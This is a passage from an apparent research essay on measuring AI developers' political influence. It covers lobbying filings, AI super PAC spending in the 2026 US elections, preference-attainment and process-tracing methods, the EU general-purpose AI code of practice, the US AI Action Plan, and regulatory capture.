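Companies also lobby because they are in trouble. Anthropic's lobbying spending set records in each of the first two quarters of 2026. In the first, the company was fighting the Pentagon over the permitted uses of its models. In the second, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that, by Axios's account, led to its models "going dark". Meta's $8 million quarter in early 2025 coincided with an antitrust case against it. Axios observed in July 2025 that Nvidia was securing major wins in Washington while spending less than other technology giants.

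A simple comparison of lobbying spending and success can mislead, because a developer that officials already favour has less reason to spend. Suppose an administration likes one developer and will decide in its favour with probability 0.8 whether or not it lobbies, so the developer spends $300,000. A second developer has made enemies and would win with probability 0.2 without lobbying and 0.4 with heavy lobbying, so it spends $2 million. An analyst who compares budgets with results will find that the bigger spender wins half as often and may conclude that lobbying backfires, even though it raised the second developer's probability of winning by 0.2 and did nothing for the first. An analyst who ranks the two by budget would call the second more powerful, although officials treat it worse.

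A partial remedy is to record when threats arose as well as when the money was spent. If a developer's budget rises in the quarter after an adverse decision, the increase is probably a reaction. If it rises before anyone has proposed a rule, the increase looks more like an attempt to set the agenda. A small budget is just as hard to interpret, because of the structural power that Hacker and Pierson describe.

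Honest disclosure can also make a firm look more powerful than its rivals. Suppose two developers each spend $2 million on influencing Congress. One uses its own registered staff and reports the full amount. The other spends $700,000 on registered lobbyists and $1.3 million on public relations, unregistered advisers and grants to sympathetic institutes. Filings would show the first spending nearly three times as much as the second. Company structure and location distort comparisons in similar ways. Spending is easier to add up for a firm that files under one name than for one with several subsidiaries, and a company based in a country with a weak register will appear to lobby less than an American one. Researchers should therefore compare developers only within one register and under one counting rule, and publish beside each total a list of the entities it covers and the channels it leaves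 out.

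## Counting election money and testing whether it worked

Besides lobbying legislators, a company can try to influence who gets elected. Committees concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the US midterm elections of November 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of these committees are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. They report their donors and the date, amount and target of each campaign expense to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). These reports are much more detailed than lobbying filings.

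Two networks account for most of the money. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Each has one committee for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans.

### Whose money counts as a developer's

The narrowest rule counts only what a company itself gives for use in elections, and by that rule Meta is far ahead. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned online tracker, showed in June 2026 that Meta had a $45 million committee and a $20 million committee, both dormant. Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million by then. Some of them work on state races in Texas and Illinois, which federal totals leave out.

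OpenAI and Anthropic both score zero under this rule. OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. Anthropic (2026) announced it had given $40 million in total to Public First Action, the nonprofit that runs the Public First network, on condition that none of it influences the election of any candidate. Federal contractors may not give to super PACs, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*, so a developer with government contracts that wants to spend on elections needs another route, such as an ordinary company PAC, which gives money directly to candidates. Anthropic formed one in April. Its staff fund it voluntarily, giving up to $5,000 each per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

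A broader count also includes gifts from executives and staff. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of the election-money tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. The tracker's page on the rival network, *Public First*, lists $3.15 million from Anthropic employees, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

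Trackers usually assign individuals' gifts to the employer named on the donor's form, as Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes, but this can misstate a company's position. A researcher at Meta's AI laboratory gave $100,000 to Public First's committees, so a count based only on the form would credit Meta with supporting the camp opposed to its own.

The next rule adds donations from investors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $50 million between them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the network's backers as OpenAI's president and its investors. But the firm has stakes in many AI companies, and nothing shows that the money was given on OpenAI's behalf, so it makes more sense to treat Andreessen Horowitz as a separate political actor.

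The widest rule also counts gifts that the recipient may not spend on elections, because a restricted gift can free up other money. Suppose a nonprofit splits $20 million from other donors evenly between public education and elections, then receives another $20 million that it may spend only on education. If it moves all the other donors' money into elections, its election spending rises from $10 million to $20 million, although none of the restricted gift paid for an advertisement. Public First Action had other donors to draw on, since it said in June that it had raised more than $80 million in all (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). How much Anthropic's gifts added to its election spending depends on what it would have spent on education without them, which outsiders cannot observe.

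The table gives the totals in millions of dollars. Each row includes the money in the row above, and all the figures are minimums.

| What the rule counts | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own gifts for elections | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus gifts by executives, their spouses and staff | 65.1 | 25 | 3.2 |
| Plus gifts by major investors | 65.1 | 75 | 3.2 |
| Plus gifts to nonprofits that may not use them on elections | 65.1 | 75 | 43.2 |

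Meta leads under the first two rules and OpenAI under the other two, while Anthropic's total ranges from zero to $43.2 million. Publishing one figure without naming the rule hides how much the ranking depends on it, so it is better to publish all four rows. It is also better to test whether each network's spending worked as a whole, because the networks decided where the money went.

### Hidden donors and hidden payees

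Nonprofits are the main way to hide the source of election money, because they need not name their donors. Transformer's tracker covers the Public First network's Democratic committee in *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and its Republican one in *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The two committees had raised $29.2 million by the end of September, of which $23.3 million, or 80 per cent, came from the nonprofit Public First Action. FEC records list the nonprofit as the donor but do not show who funded it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* contrasts this with Leading the Future, whose super PACs name all their donors. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, but it runs issue campaigns and does not fund the super PACs.

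In a complaint to the FEC in May 2026, the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleged that Leading the Future's two main spending committees had sent 96.8 and 94.4 per cent of their money to two new companies. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and used mail-centre addresses in Nevada, and neither had a website. By late October 2026, more than $30 million had passed through such companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. Researchers know who funded the advertisements, but this arrangement prevents them from telling how much went on airtime and how much on consultants' fees, or whether the committees used the same suppliers as the candidates they supported.

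Fundraising claims also need checking against the filings. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). The watchdog's complaint gives a figure of over $125 million, but Citation Needed's tracker shows the super PACs receiving $80.8 million over the whole campaign. The network's own figure may include money for its nonprofit. The complaint lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm, while the tracker lists $50 million from all three combined, so the complaint probably counted the same money twice.

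### Why a win rate misleads

Leading the Future's founders modelled it on Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry. After the 2026 elections, a Fairshake spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. (Her count, 84 wins in 92 races, differs slightly from the spokesman's.) About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to support the losing side. The most the crypto industry spent on a single race was $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio, and Brown won.

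A win rate says little unless it is compared with the record the same bets would have produced without the money. Let π be the chance, judged before a committee spends anything, that its side will win a given race. The number of wins to expect with no influence at all is the sum of these chances:

E = π₁ + π₂ + … + πₙ

Suppose that each of Fairshake's 74 favourites had a 97 per cent chance of winning and each of the 18 competitive races was a coin toss. A committee with no influence would then win about 81 of the 92 races on average, or 88 per cent (74 × 0.97 + 18 × 0.5 = 80.8). Fairshake won 84, about three more, but luck alone would typically move the total by two or three wins in either direction (the standard deviation is 2.6). In a real election the total would vary more, because a national swing to one party moves many races at once.

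Spending may have helped a group's candidates even if they did poorly in close races. If Fairshake's spending had raised its side's chances by five percentage points in each of the 18 close races, it would have added an average of 0.9 wins across all of them, too few to notice. Vote shares are therefore more useful than wins. A researcher can compare each candidate's margin with a forecast made before the spending began, then see whether candidates with more outside money did better than their forecasts.

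A forecast used to test whether election spending worked must predate the spending. White's tracker counts a race as competitive if the Cook Political Report, an independent newsletter, rates it a toss-up or leaning to one party, and it uses Cook's ratings from late October (Citation Needed's *Elections*). By then the committees had been advertising for months. If their money had turned a close race into a safe one, the tracker would count the race as safe and miss the effect.

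Committees have reasons to back near-certain winners, even if the money doesn't change who wins. White argues that Fairshake does it to reward loyalty and improve its win rate. Donations from AI companies and their executives directly to candidates follow a similar pattern. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, received $108,887 and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, received $104,300, though both held safe seats. Because the money was split so evenly and neither leader needed it to win, it looks like an attempt to gain access, so a researcher should look for its effects in what Congress does afterwards.

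### The AI committees' record

Sledge found that the two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, mostly on competitive races. By late October, only 5 per cent of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

In the primaries, Leading the Future's win rate looked as good as Fairshake's. Of the first 28 candidates it supported, 25 won their primaries, one lost and two had not yet faced voters. The results in close general-election races were very different. The table covers competitive races that news organizations had called by 4 November and in which a committee focused on AI had backed a side. Its figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and include primary spending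 on the same candidates. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group outside the two networks.

| Network | Races its side won | Races its side lost | Spent on winners | Spent on losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | None | South Carolina Senate, North Carolina 1st | 0 | $4.6 million |
| Public First | Colorado 8th, Nebraska Senate | Alabama 2nd | $0.9 million | $1.0 million |
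| Alliance for a Better Future | None | Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas Senate | 0 | $2.1 million |

The candidates favored by the three groups won two of the nine races, and roughly nine dollars in ten went to losers. All seven losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, so the losses alone don't show that the money failed. A fair comparison is with Republicans in equally close races who received no AI money. If those Republicans also lost, the money made little difference, and if they did better, it may have done harm.

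In Dahl's terms, the committees' power over some of these races may have been negative. The Democrat who won in South Carolina called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and on the same day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger over data centres. But supporting data centres can make a candidate unpopular even without a super PAC's backing, and only a comparison of similar candidates could separate the two effects.

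Combining the networks' figures would also be a mistake, because they want different laws. Public First opposed the incumbent who lost in Colorado, so it counts the result as a success, but Leading the Future has no reason to do so.

### The Bores race

Most of the argument about whether AI money works is about the New York primary in Mukunda's column. Alex Bores, a New York State legislator who wrote an AI regulation bill, lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress on 23 June 2026. Leading the Future had attacked him, and Public First had supported him.

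Sledge puts the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, 42 per cent of everything they spent in the primaries. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) gives a total of $23.2 million, with Public First's Democratic committee spending $15.03 million to support him and Leading the Future's spending $8.16 million to oppose him. Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) reaches its higher figure by including other committees that favoured safety rules. Comparing the cost of this race with another requires using the same list of committees for both.

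Under the tracker's rule, a committee achieves its goal if a candidate it opposes loses, so Leading the Future succeeded when Bores lost. That result is weak evidence of influence, because observers had expected the winner, Micah Lasher, to beat Bores, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million supporting Lasher. Lasher won the nomination with 39 per cent of the vote and then promised to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores, so the nominee's position on AI regulation was no closer to Leading the Future's.

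A victory is hard to interpret because the winners' own campaigns often say little about AI. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries in March, the AI and crypto committees' advertisements rarely mentioned their industries and focused on opposing President Trump. A candidate who wins on that message has no mandate from voters to deregulate AI, though they may feel obligated to the committee.

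### Testing whether the money frightens legislators

The industry cites its many winners as evidence that its spending works, and critics cite its losses in close races. Both assume that the money has its effect in the elections themselves. But Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the committees' strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Mukunda made the same point about fear. Public First's spending signals the opposite, that legislators who champion regulation will have support.

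The evidence so far is mixed. Transformer predicted in February that other Democrats would become more fearful of AI regulation if Bores lost. Yet Lasher embraced regulation on the night of his victory, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded after the June primaries that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced". However, candidates who speak out are easier to find than legislators who quietly drop a bill, because the latter leave no record of the decision.

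Researchers can test for deterrence by studying legislators whom no committee has attacked. For each one, they would record, with dates, the AI bills the legislator introduced or co-sponsored, votes on AI bills, and public positions in press releases, social media posts and hearings. The record should begin at least two years before August 2025, when Leading the Future launched.

Fear of a super PAC should affect some legislators more than others. Those who face a contested primary soon are exposed to the threat, as are state legislators who hope to run for Congress, as Bores did. Legislators who are retiring are sheltered from it, and so are senators who do not face voters until 2030. The estimate is the change among exposed legislators minus the change among sheltered ones:

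D = (exposed after − exposed before) − (sheltered after − sheltered before)

Suppose legislators in both groups introduced an average of 0.5 AI safety bills a year before the committees appeared. Afterwards, the exposed group introduces 0.7 and the sheltered group 1.0. Then D = 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which suggests that the committees' money deterred 0.3 bills per legislator each year. Looking only at the exposed legislators would miss this effect, because bills became more common in both groups as AI became a bigger issue.

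That conclusion holds only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Researchers can check whether they moved together before August 2025, and whether the gap also appears on subjects that the committees ignore, such as farm policy. If it does, fear of AI money is not the cause. They should also analyze each party and level of government separately, because President Trump was pressing for a federal framework to override state AI laws during the same period (Jenkins 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Republican state legislators may have dropped bills to avoid a quarrel with him. Bill counts also miss legislators who weaken their bills before introducing them, so someone who does not know which group each bill came from should score how strict it is.

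A result near zero could mean that the threats did not frighten legislators, or that the effects of Leading the Future's threats and Public First's promises cancelled out. Comparing legislators in places where only one network has been active would help distinguish these explanations.

The November results allow a second test. White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear the crypto committees, and the same reasoning applies to the AI committees that copied them. If fear was holding exposed legislators back, they should introduce more and stricter AI bills in 2027, and the gap between them and their sheltered colleagues should narrow. If the gap stays the same, either something else caused it or the $20 million that Leading the Future still holds is enough to deter them.

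## Comparing what developers asked for with what governments decided

Records of developers' lobbying and election spending don't show what they got out of it. Researchers can study this by comparing each developer's requests with what governments decided. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, describes three ways to measure influence. Preference attainment measures how close the outcome comes to an actor's wishes. Attributed influence relies on asking participants or observers who had influence. Process tracing follows a decision step by step to see whether an actor's efforts caused it. Researchers can also check whether wording from a company's submission appears in the final text.

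### Measuring how far a policy moved

Political scientists have recently converged on preference attainment, according to Vannoni (2026), in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*. Suppose a government is writing rules for AI audits, and a researcher scores every document for strictness from 0 (no rules) to 100 (the strictest rules anyone has proposed). The government's draft scores 80. A developer's ideal is 20, the campaigners' ideal is 100, and the final text scores 50. An actor's gain is

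G = |ideal − draft| − |ideal − final|

The developer began 60 points from its ideal and ended 30 points away, so it gained 30. The campaigners began 20 points away and ended 50 away, so they lost 30.

These figures measure success. To measure influence, the researcher has to replace the draft with c, the text that the government would have adopted if the developer had done nothing:

I = |ideal − c| − |ideal − final|

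Suppose the government's draft scores 80 for strictness and the final text scores 50. The developer's influence is c minus 50, where c is the score the government would have chosen without the developer's involvement. If the government would have kept its draft, c is 80 and the influence is 30. If a new minister wanted lighter rules and would have chosen 50 anyway, the influence is zero. If c is 65, the influence is 15. The draft, the submissions and the final text are identical in all three cases, so a researcher cannot tell from them which case is true.

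The political scientist Daniel Carpenter raises the same difficulty about regulatory capture, in which a regulator consistently serves the industry instead of the public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his point that a rule's agreement with one group's preferences is not enough to establish capture.

Actors who lose ground may still have had influence. If the final text would have scored 30 without the campaigners, they moved it 20 points towards their ideal, even though it ended up 30 points further from that ideal than the draft was. Dür warns that studies often miss this kind of defensive lobbying.

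The choice of starting point can reverse the result. The reversion point is the policy that applies if the government adopts nothing, which in this example is 0 if there are no audit rules yet. Measured from there, the campaigners gain 50 points and the developer loses 10. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014), a study of EU lobbying, found that assessments of success differ depending on whether they include a reversion point, but that different ways of including it give similar results.

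Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, argue that business is less successful than citizen groups in EU lawmaking, although it can protect its interests when interest groups are not in serious conflict. *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union* also concludes that business often loses. The choice of baseline may help explain these findings, because a company that prefers no law is worse off whenever a legislature passes one, however much the company shaped the details. Researchers should therefore publish a company's gain measured both from the draft law and from the reversion point, meaning the rules that would apply if no law passed.

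Another approach compares actors two at a time. The actor whose position is closer to the final decision scores 1, the other scores 0, and a tie gives each a half. In the audit example, the developer beats the campaigners because it is 30 points from the final text and they are 50 points away. The researcher then discounts wins that an actor owes to stronger allies or outside events, and adds up the rest. With 20 actors there are 190 pairs to judge. This method penalizes actors with extreme positions, who may move a policy a long way and still end up far from it. Dür suspects this is why a study of the 1992 climate convention rated the United States as much less influential than the EU and Japan.

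### Establishing what a developer wanted

All these calculations depend on knowing the policy a developer actually wants most, and public statements are a poor guide to it. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, coded 505 submissions to a European Commission consultation in 2020, a year before the Commission proposed its AI Act. Every type of organization supported some regulation, but businesses wanted laxer rules than the others did, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. Coding each company only as for or against regulation would have missed most of the disagreement.

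Hacker and Pierson warn that a public request may also already be a concession. Suppose the developer in the audit example wants 20 but asks for 60 because it thinks 20 is unattainable. Its measured gain is then 20 − 10 = 10 points, but its true gain is 30.

Researchers can use private documents, such as the AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which became public in October 2026. A draft bill states a company's requests in legal language, so researchers can score each clause now and compare it with whatever Congress enacts. They can also compare the bill with Anthropic's public submission to the White House in 2025. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) reports that this submission called for mandatory tests if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks. Differences between the bill and the submission would show how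 far the company's private and public requests diverge, or how its views changed in between. However, a bill meant to win votes already contains concessions, so even a private draft can understate what a company wants.

A single score for a whole law does not show which parts a company cared about. Suppose a law has ten clauses and a developer gets its way on two. Its success rate is 20 per cent, but if those two clauses account for 80 per cent of the law's cost to the company, its success rate weighted by importance is 80 per cent. Researchers can estimate such weights from the space a company gives each clause in its submission, or from its own cost estimates, although the company could manipulate both.

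Scoring thousands of documents by hand is slow, so some researchers use software. Heike Klüver's 2013 book on EU lobbying covers 56 policy issues and more than 2,500 interest groups. Klüver compared the Commission's initial proposals, the groups' submissions and the final texts using Wordfish, a program that estimates a document's position from how often it uses each word (Voltolini 2013, *Book Review*). If campaigners often write "redress" and companies often write "burden", a final text that uses "burden" more than the first proposal did has probably moved towards the companies. Voltolini's main criticism is that the data leave out groups that lobby without answering consultations.

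Klüver's *Die Macht der Informationen* (2012), an analysis of 2,696 groups, also found that a group's success depended less on its own efforts than on how much information its whole coalition gave the EU institutions. A coalition here means all the groups that want the same result on an issue, even if they never speak to each other. If a developer, two trade associations and a hundred small firms all ask for the same change, preference attainment credits each of them with the full gain, though the developer's own influence may be a small part of it.

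### Asking who had influence

Surveys are simpler to run and can pick up private contacts that leave no documents. A researcher can ask companies to rate their own influence or each other's, or ask independent experts to rate it. Dür notes that companies and lobby groups may answer strategically. A trade association may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In studies of EU trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained about the other's influence.

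Experts have less to gain, but they may repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful. This is a serious flaw for anyone trying to separate political power from market power. If experts judge a developer's influence partly by its size, their answers will match its market share even if influence and market share are unrelated.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 drew many such judgements. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the plan was "written by Big Tech interests", as quoted in its *White House Unveils Sweeping Plan to Win Global AI Race Through Deregulation*. The institute had helped organize a rival plan supported by more than 90 groups, so its statement is evidence of what opponents believed.

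Interviews with less partisan experts are more useful. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting and 13 mentioned advocacy. The interviews predate the Action Plan and the AI super PACs, so they are now mainly a record of what experts feared at the time. The number of experts who mentioned a channel also does not show how much that channel changed policy.

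Dür describes a method by Arts and Verschuren in which the researcher asks both a company and the other main participants about the company's influence. The researcher then checks their accounts against an independent reconstruction of events.

### Tracing a decision: the EU code of practice

To trace a process, a researcher records what a company wanted, what it did, which officials it reached, how they responded, and whether the result matched what it wanted. The method's weakness is that evidence may be missing. If lobbyists and officials met in private, the researcher may find no record of it and wrongly conclude that nothing happened. Dür therefore expects process tracing to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it. A researcher who uses both can treat the results as rough lower and upper estimates.

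A good test case is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of voluntary commitments that help developers comply with the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, followed the drafting up to the third version in early 2025.

Its strongest evidence concerns discrimination. The second draft separated "systemic" risks, which developers had to assess, from additional risks that they only had to consider. In confidential papers to EU member states, Google and Microsoft both asked the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional list. The third draft did so, and it also weakened copyright commitments that the companies had criticized. For example, it replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with a promise to make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of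 infringing output.

The companies also had better access. Nearly 400 organizations took part, but only model developers could attend special workshops with the people leading the drafting. Fifteen US companies made up almost half of the reported list of invitees. Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

This evidence meets Dahl's two conditions, since the companies acted first and had a connection to the drafters. It doesn't show what the third draft would have contained without the companies' involvement. The Commission was already turning towards deregulation. In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". But Meta and Google had criticized the code a week earlier, so her promise may have been a response to lobbying. The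 US government was also pressing the EU. Its letter calling the code too burdensome became public only in late April, after the third draft, so it is a less likely cause of the changes in that draft than Vice President Vance's criticism of EU rules in February.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and several of its sources were anonymous. The Commission had not answered the group's questions before publication. A stronger study would list everything Google and Microsoft requested, including what they did not get, and ask the drafters why they made each change. If the drafters also weakened clauses that no company had mentioned, a general political shift would be the better explanation.

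The companies had another source of influence, because a voluntary code has little effect unless developers sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One campaigner said the code would be "a joke" if the companies stayed out. The Commission published the final version in July 2025. Google and Microsoft signed, and Meta refused.

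### Matching the wording

Google and Microsoft worded their requests about discrimination identically. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two coordinated, which is likely, although both could have copied a trade association's text. Either way, the identical wording is evidence that companies cooperated, not that officials copied from them.

To test for that, a researcher compares two drafts, isolates the words that the drafters added, and searches for runs of, say, eight or more of them in submissions the drafters had already received. Suppose the drafters added 400 words and 60 of them, or 15 per cent, match a developer's submission. The researcher then looks for a common source. If 45 of the 60 words come from an international standard that both texts quote, only 15 remain, or less than 4 per cent of the added words. The researcher should then repeat the search with submissions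 from universities and campaigners to see whether that share is unusual.

A long match with no other source is strong evidence that officials used a company's text, but they may have already agreed with it. Matching also misses deletions, which are often what companies want. When the drafters of the EU code moved discrimination from one list to the other, they added almost no new words for a program to find.

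### The US AI Action Plan

The American plan is the best documented AI case for preference attainment, because the White House invited comments in February 2025 and published all 10,068 of them in April. The final plan followed on 23 July. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with the 755 comments that came from organizations. The table shows some companies' requests, as reported by Carvão and colleagues and the IAPP, beside the IAPP's account of the plan.

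| Request | Companies | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money |
| Support open models, which anyone can download | Meta, IBM | Supported research on open models |
| Stricter export controls | Anthropic | Gave export controls high priority |
| Required tests for national security risks | Anthropic | Promised more evaluation but set no binding safeguards |
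| Training for workers | Amazon, Google | Promised investment in AI skills |

Every company in the table got at least part of what it asked for, but the plan left out copyright, which nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals had raised. It also left out a privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses, which many organizations wanted. Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Whose Voice Counts?*, using software that sorts texts by topic. They found that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns with security, policies and development, and gives less prominence to individuals' worries about AI's impact on life.

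When a government decision covers the same topic as a developer's request, that is weaker evidence of influence than when it takes the same position. Meta and Anthropic both wrote about export controls, but Meta opposed them for open models and Anthropic wanted them tightened. Counting topics with a program would suggest that the plan reflects the concerns of both.

Carpenter's objection is strong here. The president ordered the removal of barriers to American AI leadership in January, before the White House asked for comments, so the comments cannot have caused that decision. The Biden administration's order on AI also included investment in skills, so Amazon and Google would probably have got it under either president. The plan also attacks "woke AI", which was a priority for only a few of the organizations that commented, and this shows that the administration had aims of its own.

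Comparing comments with the plan can also understate influence, because it misses any influence that companies and their investors gained by helping to elect officials who already agreed with them. Dür calls this the selection channel. It is one reason to study election money separately.

The plan also has no legal force. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) tracked its 103 recommendations and found that, by 27 August 2026, the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly implemented 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the remaining 33 could not be verified from public records. A developer that got a request into the plan may therefore have gained nothing. For example, the plan recommended improving the financial market for computing power, but the government has not created the proposed market. Researchers should score the plan when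 it is published and again after a year or two of implementation.

### When developers want opposite things

Disputes between developers are a better test of political power than the requests they share. If all developers want lighter rules and a government that favours business adopts them, lobbying may have made no difference. But a general sympathy for business can't explain why one developer wins against another.

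Developers disagree most clearly about open models. Meta told the White House that open models strengthen the United States, while Anthropic asked for formal restrictions on powerful models outside allied countries. Suppose a scale runs from 0 (no limits on open models) to 100 (a ban), with Meta's ideal at 10 and Anthropic's at 80. If a proposal at 50 ends as a rule at 20, the outcome moves 30 points closer to Meta's ideal and 30 points further from Anthropic's. An analyst who averaged the two into an "industry" ideal of 45 would report that the industry lost 20 points, which hides Meta's gain and understates Anthropic's loss.

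The actual plan sided with Meta on this question, but that doesn't prove Meta influenced it. The administration had its own reason to support open models, since it wanted other countries to build on American technology. Meta also wasn't the only company that favored them. Nvidia later led other American companies in forming an alliance for open AI, according to the Wilson Center. The researcher would have to find out whether officials changed their view after hearing from any of these companies.

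Researchers also need to code requests precisely. Anthropic asked for stricter export controls, and in June 2026 the administration imposed one on Anthropic's own models, after the company's partners reported ways around the models' safeguards. A researcher who coded the request and the decision only as "export controls" would record a victory for Anthropic and miss that the administration had made no major revisions to the existing, separate controls on advanced chips.

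### Counting comments and the evidence in them

The number of comments a group submits to a consultation is poor evidence of its influence. Carvão and colleagues used a language model to sort the comments on the Action Plan and found that 16 came from large technology companies and 9,318 from civil society, a group that included individuals, universities and trade associations. If the number of comments decided policy, the technology companies would have had almost no effect.

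Responses to Britain's consultation on copyright and AI were just as lopsided. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book on AI and creative work, reports that there were 11,514. Of the 10,112 submitted through the online portal, 88 per cent wanted developers to license copyrighted works in all cases. Only 3 per cent supported the government's preferred option, which would have let developers train on works unless the owners opted out. The respondents chose to take part, and many were creators with a stake in the result, so the figures do not measure public opinion.

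For a study of influence, it matters more that the government had a preferred option before the consultation opened. If developers influenced that choice, they did so earlier, and the evidence would be in ministers' meetings and correspondence from before the launch. The result also depends on the starting point. If a government drops the opt-out plan, developers have lost compared with the consultation proposal, but nothing has changed compared with existing law.

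Officials may not use the comments they collect. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States, which drew 510, 73 and 326 responses respectively, and found little sign that policymakers responded to what they heard. Comments are still a good record of what companies wanted, even where companies got it by other means.

Tran and colleagues instead tested whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that others cannot match. They collected 40 requests for comment on AI from ten US federal agencies, choosing only those that led to a government response such as guidance or a report. Removing short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns cut the number of comments from 13,698 to 2,664. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, and checked its output against a set they had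 labelled by hand.

Government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters, including companies, universities and civil society groups, produced 55 per cent of all self-citations.

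These results count against the idea that companies capture regulators through the volume of evidence in public comments. They are weaker evidence about influence in general, because a citation count does not measure how persuasive a source is, and a company that can brief officials in person has less need to cite anything. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies may leave the formal arguments to the associations that represent them. The study also did not compare the comments with the agencies' decisions, so it cannot show whose evidence mattered.

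Research on other federal rules shows how hard that last step is. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yackee and others which found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Earlier studies had found little sign of this. Studies that used software to analyse large numbers of comments found at best weak links between requests and final rules. Love analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly from well-resourced groups, apparently to protect their rules against legal challenge. A researcher who treated an agency's mentions of a developer as evidence of influence would therefore count some requests that the agency rejected.

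### When success amounts to regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is a stronger claim than influence, and what a researcher has to prove depends on how capture is defined. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) quotes Shapiro's definition, under which capture occurs when agencies consistently adopt policies that the regulated companies favour. On that definition, a long record of agreement is enough to show capture, even though agencies sometimes agree with companies because the companies are right, in which case the public loses nothing.

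Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). A researcher must state what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could contradict, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. The researcher also needs evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

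None of the AI cases meets this standard yet. For the EU code, there is good evidence of what the companies intended and did, but the drafters and the campaigners disagree about what the public interest requires. For the Action Plan, there is plenty of evidence of agreement, but the administration had set its direction before the comments came in, and a single document cannot show a consistent pattern. In the British case, the government's preferred option clearly conflicted with most responses, but the responses alone don't show what developers did to bring this about.

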